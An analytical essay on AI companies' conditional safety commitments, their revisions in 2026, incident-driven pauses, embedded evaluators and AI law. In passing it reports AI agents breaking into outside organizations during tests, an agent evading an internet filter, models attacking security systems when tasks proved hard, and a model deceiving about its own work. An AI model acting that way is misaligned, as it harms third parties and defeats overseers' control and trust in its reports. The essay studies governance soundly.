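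Adding safeguards as a precaution may even have been the fastest way to launch. Anthropic noted that as models get closer to a threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have crossed it. A company with safeguards ready can release the model and finish the evaluation later, while one that wants to prove it doesn't need them must finish the evaluation first. So these decisions are evidence that the companies took the risk seriously enough to prepare for it, but they don't show how much delay the companies would have accepted.

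Anthropic decided to build the ASL-3 protections before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them, and OpenAI had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year before it released ChatGPT agent. An optimist who saw a 2 percent chance of reaching the threshold wouldn't have done this work, so the managers either expected to reach it soon or valued the safeguards highly. In both cases, the commitment probably gave their staff a date to work towards.

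Developers have since found ways to make safeguards interfere less with sales. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos has a different level of protection. A company that can sell a restricted version to everyone has less reason to resist concluding that its model is dangerous.

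A developer has much more reason to resist concluding that its model has met a threshold if it would then have to stop, as it might at OpenAI's "Critical" level or under Anthropic's original promise to pause. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who by then had worked on Anthropic's policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But this pressure would make developers more willing to acknowledge meeting a threshold when it requires only safeguards, so the cases in which they did so are probably the easy ones.

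xAI's experience supports that suspicion. Its framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. As Gallagher recounts, a week later xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. The threshold was as exact as a speed limit, but the company still decided which models it covered.

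## AI commitments to stop, and what became of them

The promise to stop is the most burdensome part of an if-then commitment. A company that adds safeguards spends some money and computing power, but one that halts development may lose customers and researchers to rivals that continue. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in 2023 to halt under certain conditions. Anthropic withdrew most of its promise in February 2026, before it ever had to keep it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the level at which the company's rule on halting applied, and two days later it began releasing the model with extra safeguards. Both companies also paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, mainly after security incidents involving their models.

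### The pledges of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required a pause in both development and deployment if safeguards weren't ready, as the research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. METR helped write the policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' article *Scaling AI Safely*. Anthropic kept the pledge when it rewrote the policy in October 2024, describing it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

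In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI committed to grading each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act independently. It would grade each model once without safeguards and once with them. With safeguards, a model had to score medium or below for OpenAI to release it, and high or below for OpenAI to develop it further.

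So a model with critical abilities could still go on sale if its safeguards brought it down two levels, to medium. In cybersecurity, a critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software project without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. A medium one might only double a skilled hacker's speed. OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard, and it would let work that made a model safer continue during any halt. It also wanted "dependable evidence" that a critical model wouldn't start critical-level tasks unless told to.

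In a hypothetical example OpenAI included, its staff discover a better way of prompting models and forecast that a model in training will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training that model until it has safeguards that would keep the risk at high, and an outside auditor confirms that the safeguards work before the risk becomes critical. OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year, which would have let it rehearse such a halt.

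Google DeepMind left itself more options. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper quotes the company's 2024 framework. If safeguards weren't ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw straight away that he and OpenAI disagreed about how much to give up. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he was glad that they could "talk price" but thought "our prices are often still far apart". He also thought OpenAI had set its critical thresholds too high.

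### An exception for careless rivals

METR proposed its escape clause so that cautious developers wouldn't slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. Under the conditions quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a company would have to exhaust its other options, including lobbying intensively for regulation, and keep working with governments on limits for every developer, including itself. It would also have to state clearly that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe.

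The last requirement discouraged companies from using the clause, because a company could keep scaling only by announcing that its own product was dangerous. Few would do that merely to keep up with a competitor.

The clause depended on the company knowing when its models had become dangerous. Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4 suggests that a company may not know. Karnofsky writes that nine months after Anthropic added ASL-3 protections as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in that position can't honestly announce an immediate catastrophe. But it also can't show that its model is safe, so a strict policy would still require it to stop if it lacked the safeguards.

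Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and thinks METR's wording reflects an overestimate of how much the world would learn from evaluations. He also doubts that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. He expects other developers to learn instead that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) added its own exception. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must confirm the facts rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Unlike METR's clause, this one doesn't require the company to call its own model dangerous. Because the standard for OpenAI's safeguards depends partly on the rival's, a very careless competitor would let OpenAI relax them a great deal, unless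 the condition about overall risk prevented it.

### What Anthropic changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic explains that its previous policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The company has now divided that commitment into a list of safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do and a list of stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

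The lists differ most at the highest threshold, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states couldn't cause a catastrophe with it, whether as customers or by stealing it. Anthropic doesn't promise to wait until it can make this argument itself, but it plans to research better security, keep complete records of its AI development, check its models' behaviour systematically and publish a report that an outside expert reviews.

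Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

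Both conditions are hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has five serious competitors and is 90 percent sure that each one isn't close behind. If these judgments are independent, the chance that none of the five is close is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, which is hardly clear evidence. The arithmetic is similar for whether all five have good safeguards. If several companies are close together and at least one is careless, Anthropic promises no delay. It considers this situation likely enough to prepare for.

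In other respects, the new policy requires more of the company. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its public models and its riskiest internal ones, explaining whether their benefits justify the danger. If it defends a decision largely by citing the risks that other developers create anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though missing a goal doesn't oblige it to stop anything.

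Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 (2026) still has the appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", so reaching a threshold hadn't produced evidence that would persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher safety levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". It could have defined these levels loosely enough to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

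Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, says the change was mainly about fixing design flaws, and wasn't prompted by a high level of risk from current models or a sudden loss of hope in regulation. The worst flaw, in his view, was the pressure he felt to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

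He also denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main goal. He wanted companies to build safeguards faster, test practices that laws could later require, and help people agree on the dangers. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments, so the old pledge was never strictly unconditional. But he concedes that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause alone, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that.

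Karnofsky thinks a company works harder towards a goal its staff believe they can reach. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record. His evidence is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which required many busy teams to cooperate. He doubts the company would have achieved it without its policy. But Anthropic had attached the threat of a pause to that goal too. He believes most of the motivation came from having a public goal that leadership supported, and admits nobody yet knows whether the roadmap will work as well without the threat.

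Some readers of Karnofsky's post objected. One commenter had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more troubled that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility for getting governments to regulate. Karnofsky also responds to the worry that Anthropic would start a race to the bottom by going first. He doesn't believe any leading developer would pause for long because of such a policy, so he sees little harm in admitting it. He thinks regulators would be right to conclude that they can't leave safety to companies.

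This defence weakens the original idea. Some pessimists accepted if-then commitments because development would stop at a dangerous capability, but Karnofsky now says he didn't expect companies to stop alone.

The change also falls short of the openness METR asked for in one respect, because Anthropic no longer has to exhaust its other options before going ahead, which METR's clause required. Anthropic did announce the change publicly and explain it at length, and it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks. If it relies on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must also report what it has done to encourage regulation.

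### Whether a lone pause does any good

Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. For example, if five companies sell equally dangerous models and one withdraws, a terrorist can still use another, so the withdrawal achieves very little.

A model that might do harm by itself, such as by sabotaging the company's research or breaking into other people's computers, is a separate danger. Suppose that each of five companies has such a model, with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

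1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 percent

If one company stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 percent. Stopping lowers the chance by almost one percentage point, nearly as much as it would if the company had no rivals.

The benefit of the pause could still disappear. If the pause encouraged the other four companies to take more risks, raising their chances from 1 percent to 1.25 percent each, the total would be back at 4.9 percent. Anthropic could also lose the money and influence it uses for safety research. Whether these effects would be large enough to cancel the benefit is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic offers no estimate. Its argument is therefore strong for misuse by customers when equally capable models are easy to get, and much weaker for harm that a company's own model might do inside the company. For sabotage by its models, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendation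 for the industry, but it gives no guarantee.

### Astra and the rule on critical models

OpenAI had much less warning than in its worked example. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on results from the previous few days. On 1 September, it confirmed the critical designation, its first for any model, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

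OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. Working with human experts, the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. It also found operating system flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control. In a test with 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, it found and used two others that nobody had reported.

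To release Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more requests and added monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorized. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to its advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also set traps to see whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when they couldn't solve a task honestly. It reported that Sol did so in 56 percent of one set of trials and Astra in none.

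OpenAI had rewritten its rule in 2025, so there are two versions to compare with what it did.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical in cybersecurity | Exploits unknown flaws in all software projects, or carries out new attacks from a general goal | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new attacks from a general goal |
| Further development | Only if the risk is high or below with safeguards | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
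| Release | Only if the risk is medium or below with safeguards | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

Under the 2023 wording, Astra might not have counted as critical, because finding flaws in a browser and an operating system falls far short of finding them in all software. It might still have qualified through its ability to carry out new attacks. OpenAI lowered this threshold in 2025, which a company would not do if it only wanted to avoid its own rule.

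The 2023 rule was stricter about release, though. It would have required OpenAI to show that the public version of Astra, with its safeguards, posed no more than a medium risk. OpenAI published no such score in September because it had dropped the medium level in 2025, saying that the lower levels played no part in its decisions. The refusal rate can't substitute for that score because it leaves out the other layers of defence, and OpenAI could also have counted the limits on access as a safeguard. It is therefore unclear whether Astra would have passed the 2023 test.

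The 2025 rule on development is harder to assess. One critic, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had taken a critical rating to mean "do not train further". The rule required OpenAI to halt only until it had specified suitable safeguards. After 7 August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and a significant number of other tasks, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra critical.

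On a strict reading, all further development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that the rule applied only once it had decided that the model was critical, and that it had specified safeguards by then. Its September announcement lists what the safeguards must do, such as "robustly prevent" misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" unauthorized actions, but it gives no figure that outsiders could use to judge whether the next critical model meets the standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from 2025, had already argued that the new version wasn't much of a commitment because it rarely stated how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

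OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. On 18 August, it promised to "evolve" the framework, and two weeks later it judged Astra by the 2025 definition. This wasn't a breach, because OpenAI had only said that it expected to make the update. But it had put off writing the Critical standard in 2025, and then had to work out what the standard required with a finished model awaiting release.

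The public record therefore doesn't show that OpenAI broke either version of its rule, but outsiders can't confirm that it complied. The wording lets the company decide what counts as sufficient, and checking the rest would require access to its internal decisions.

### What set off the pauses of 2026

Part of Astra's delay began before anyone thought the model might be critical. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then let tasks resume one by one as it made them safer.

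For two weeks, it also stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the company's slowdown to both the break-in and the signs that Astra might be critical. In September, the company said only that the two-week pause had followed the break-in. The break-in was probably the main cause, and the threshold then extended the delay, because OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra after 7 August.

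Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from the end of August. A month before the post, the company had revealed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests. Those break-ins were probably why it stopped the work.

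OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with tools. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the pause came after an agent in training got round an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

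Soon afterwards, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

| What the company stopped | What prompted it | Role of a written threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning | Mainly the Hugging Face break-in | Secondary |
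| OpenAI: its largest training run, until 28 August | The break-in and Astra's possible critical rating | Substantial |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training | Probably its models' break-ins | None apparent |
| OpenAI: tool use by its most capable models | Agents evading controls | None apparent |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of the model's behaviour | None apparent |

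The shelved release comes closest to the original idea, since OpenAI acted on a test result before the public could use the model. But the test measured the model's tendencies, while most if-then thresholds concern capabilities. OpenAI's 2023 requirement of dependable evidence that a critical model would stay within its instructions would have suited this case, though the reported reason didn't refer to a written rule.

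Thresholds may have mattered less here because an incident settles questions that an evaluation leaves open. After the Hugging Face break-in, nobody at OpenAI could argue that its agents were incapable of breaking into another company. People who disagreed about the size of the danger could still agree that the research computers needed better isolation, which is a low-level reason of the kind Sunstein describes. But waiting for an incident means that someone has already been harmed, and a company can't use this method for a catastrophe.

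The pauses also qualify, but don't refute, Karnofsky's claim that no company would stop alone. Both companies did so in a fiercely competitive year, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. But the pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work, while Karnofsky was talking about substantial slowdowns made because a policy required them.

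### Which explanation fits

Karnofsky says Anthropic made the change because it learned from experience, and some evidence supports him. Anthropic had seen that its staff would build difficult safeguards to meet a public goal, and it had found its thresholds much less clear than it expected. But the most important obstacle, security, was already known. RAND published its warning about it in 2024, before Anthropic renewed its pledge that October. Karnofsky also writes that he had always thought protection against state-backed thieves unachievable if powerful AI came very soon. He had hoped to "figure something out", and says he didn't expect people to treat the commitments as hard and difficult to revise, so part of what he learned was how seriously others took them.

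Vague thresholds alone don't explain the change either. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, it added the safeguards anyway. But it removed the obligation to stop when it faced the prospect of similar doubt at higher levels. The uncertainty was much the same, but the safeguards took a moderate amount of computing power, while a pause might last years.

Competition and the lack of regulation help to explain why Anthropic had so much to lose by waiting. If a law had made every developer wait, Anthropic would have lost less by doing so, and its own safeguards would have been more useful. But Anthropic acknowledged that no rival had yet forced the choice on it, and Karnofsky says the lack of regulation was not new. These pressures had existed for some time, so they can't easily account for the timing.

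A hidden disagreement about how much developers should give up for safety explains more of it. Karnofsky says he never thought unilateral commitments to pause were a good idea, while many readers thought the pledge was such a commitment. Neither side had to notice the difference while the thresholds were far away. In the earlier calculation, the optimist who thought the burden of the safeguards outweighed their benefit had a reason to leave once he thought the threshold was likely. Anthropic's leaders, who expected to reach the next thresholds soon, may have been in a similar position. Karnofsky adds that changing the policy at the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal, a reason for moving early that the calculation also suggests.

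This explanation relies heavily on one man's account, written after the decision. He reports that some people inside Anthropic worried that the roadmap would be weaker than the old commitments, and that the revision took about a year. So there was probably disagreement within the company as well as between the company and its critics. Everyone involved may still have been sincere in 2023. Managers could have meant to pause if the world was taking the danger seriously when the time came, without ever saying what they would do if it wasn't.

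OpenAI's decision on Astra is weaker evidence about what companies do when keeping a commitment is expensive, because OpenAI finished its safeguards within weeks and could sell most of the model's capabilities. It never had to choose between releasing an unprotected model and stopping for a year. Vague wording matters more here, because it let the company decide when the obligation began and when it had been met. Honest learning best explains the summer's pauses, since both companies tightened their controls after seeing what their models had done. GPT-6.1 Astra could be a harder test if making it stay within its limits takes much longer than a few weeks and a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime.

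## What can make a conditional commitment hold

OpenAI decided for itself when its rule on critical models applied, and Anthropic withdrew most of its pledge to pause while its rivals were free to continue. Researchers, legislators and the companies have proposed remedies for both problems. Most of these remedies are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence comes from laboratory experiments and other industries.

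### More precise thresholds

A vague threshold lets a company argue that its model hasn't reached it. Uncertainty about where danger begins may also stop parties from cooperating at all. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students, who played a game for money in groups of ten. Each group had to buy enough poker chips to prevent a "catastrophe" that would cost every player about €15. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought also earned each member of the group €0.05. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

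Half the groups knew that 150 chips would be enough. The others knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, and a computerized wheel picked the exact number after they had contributed their chips.

| | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 20 |
| Average number of chips bought | 153 | 79 |
| Players who bought fewer chips than they had pledged | 2 percent | 78.5 percent |
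| Result | 18 groups avoided catastrophe | Catastrophe was certain for 16 groups and at least 80 percent likely for the other four |

The payoffs explain much of the difference. If a group knows it needs 150 chips and is about to buy exactly that many, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and every chip also pays her €0.05, so she spends €1 to gain €0.20. The group as a whole gains €2 from the chip, but she would prefer that someone else buy it.

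Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets, averaging about 167 chips, and then bought fewer than half that many. They told the researchers they had made their proposals partly to encourage others to contribute. In half the groups of each kind, the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, but this made no significant difference.

The uncertainty has to become quite small before behaviour changes. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran the game with 500 students and several ranges for the threshold. They predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than 15.8 chips. When it ran from 145 to 155, four of the ten groups were certain to avoid catastrophe and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. When it ran from 140 to 160, no group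 had any chance. AI evaluations might therefore have to improve a lot before they do much for cooperation. Still, even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold, according to a review of such experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

These results support research into where the danger lies more than exact wording. The students' threshold was a fact about the game, and crossing it hurt them automatically. A company that writes an exact test score into its framework makes a breach easier to see, but it hasn't learned where the danger begins. If it ignores the score, nothing happens to it unless other people react. The students also all faced the same odds and losses, so there were no optimists among them. Barrett and Dannenberg doubted that science could remove enough of the uncertainty about climate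 thresholds. They recommended penalties that people impose, such as the trade restrictions that protected the Montreal Protocol.

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. It wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on a shared measure, perplexity, which is how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

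Perplexity can be measured exactly, but different companies can't easily use it as a common standard. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

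### Evaluators inside the company

Even an exact threshold does limited good if the developer alone decides whether a model has reached it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every leading developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

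By mid-October, six METR employees were working with Anthropic's systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk teams have, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed. Another evaluator, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has less access and needs approval to publish.

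Evaluators with this much access could reduce a developer's advantage over outsiders and check whether it kept a promise to stop. An evaluator inside OpenAI in August 2026 could have seen which work on Astra continued after the company said it couldn't rule out critical capabilities.

The arrangement is much weaker than bank supervision, though. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and both earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR also helped write Anthropic's first policy. In June 2026, Anthropic itself proposed legal rules that would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer and set up a rating and assignment system to stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

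Inspectors also have a great deal to examine. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised because they have trade secrets to protect.

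A larger team would still lack a bank supervisor's power, because a supervisor works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report what it finds. Embedded evaluators, like the whale scientists and the Ozone Trends Panel, should therefore help most when a company and its critics really disagree about the facts.

### What the law requires

A company loses very little from a report that nobody acts on. Legislators can give a developer more to lose by making it illegal to break its promises, but most of the new laws let the developer decide what to promise.

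California's SB 53 defines the catastrophes it covers as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The developer chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards, and must then follow what it has written. It may weaken these commitments if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. California can therefore punish a developer for breaking its commitments, but generally not for replacing them with easier ones.

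New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on the developer's own framework. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That wording was vague, but a company couldn't have rewritten it. Illinois' SB 315 appears to follow the same approach as the California law, without specifying a dangerous capability or the safeguard for it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation to what California and New York require.

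The European Union goes further by requiring a company whose general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, whatever the company's own framework says. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists dangers they must consider, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each company still decides what level of risk is unacceptable and which safeguards to use, but European regulators can reject its judgment and restrict or withdraw the model.

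The possible fines also differ. In the earlier example of two executives, waiting would cost $200 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly affect their decision, though the bad publicity might. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

The exact numbers in these laws mainly determine which models the laws cover. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. Ball (2025) thinks such thresholds go out of date quickly, as he writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. After the main training run, developers learned to improve models by training them to reason, and many existing thresholds would have missed the improved models. He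 would rather regulate the companies that build the most advanced models than the models themselves.

A law that enforces developers' own commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and said that its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. The new document covers models the company has released, and internal use only in some cases. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the narrower document has legal force, a company could break a promise in the more ambitious one without breaking the law.

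Ball would reward companies for accepting oversight. A developer could choose to have a government-authorized private body certify that it takes enough care. In return, people couldn't sue it for harm caused by customers misusing its models. A developer that left the scheme would lose this protection, which would probably be a large loss if it expected lawsuits. But a company that doesn't fear being sued has little reason to join, and certifiers might compete by being lenient, which Ball's plan tries to prevent. Amodei opposes giving companies legal protection merely for following AI legislation, and wants them to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care.

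### The White House accord

The American government took a much lighter approach on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of the board in charge of fixing problems.

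Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no new regulatory requirements. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as self-policing.

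The signatories named no dangerous capability and didn't promise to wait for anything, so the accord isn't an if-then commitment. It is closer to what Sunstein calls an incompletely specified agreement. Every signatory can support "robust" controls, and a company that already tests its models gives up very little by signing.

The accord could still be useful. A board committee gives worried staff somewhere to take their concerns, and rivals that have all promised to use auditors may find it harder to dismiss those auditors. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). For now, however, SB 53 does more to hold a developer to a promise, even though the developer writes the promise itself.

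### Making the case for safety first

None of these measures settles how much delay is justified, but a safety case at least makes a developer face that question earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years.

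A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to stop when it can't show that continuing is safe enough. It also partly addresses Simeon Campos's complaint about unstated risk limits, because a developer can't argue that a system is acceptably safe without some idea of how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 that would bring this approach into reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they didn't cover deployment and that OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". The company doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, since models behave in new ways as they become more capable. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety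 review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

Timing matters because a delay usually costs more once a model is finished. Suppose a delay would cost a company $30 million before a training run and $100 million afterwards, when the company has announced the model and customers expect it. A manager who values the safeguards at $40 million would accept the early delay but not the late one. By asking for the argument before training continues, the company can get the manager's support without changing the manager's mind about the danger.

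But the company could still accept a weak argument. "Acceptably safe" is as open to interpretation as "adequate", and OpenAI's internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the decisions. A developer may be unable to meet a strict standard, as Anthropic feared would happen at its higher safety levels, and would then have to pause. If the standard is loose, the developer may be delayed only by the time it takes to write the safety case.

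OpenAI cites its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the new caution. The decision is evidence that safety tests can stop a release, but it doesn't show that the company would give up a product its customers wanted. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. He also notes that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users.

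### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that would gladly wait if everyone else did may still refuse to wait alone. The earlier calculation left this out by giving the safeguards a single cost. Suppose instead that they cost 100 if a rival is also bound to wait and 1,200 if the rival is free to continue, because the company then loses its customers and its lead. Managers who value the safeguards at 1,000 face these scores:

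| | The rival stops | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 900 | −200 |
| Continue | 0 | 0 |

If q is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is worth 900q − 200(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 2/11, or about 18 percent. The managers don't need to trust their rival very much, because they gain far more from stopping together than they lose by stopping alone.

More rivals make this harder. If the company has five rivals, and the cost falls to 100 only when all of them stop, the managers need at least an 18 percent chance that all five will. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 71 percent likely to stop.

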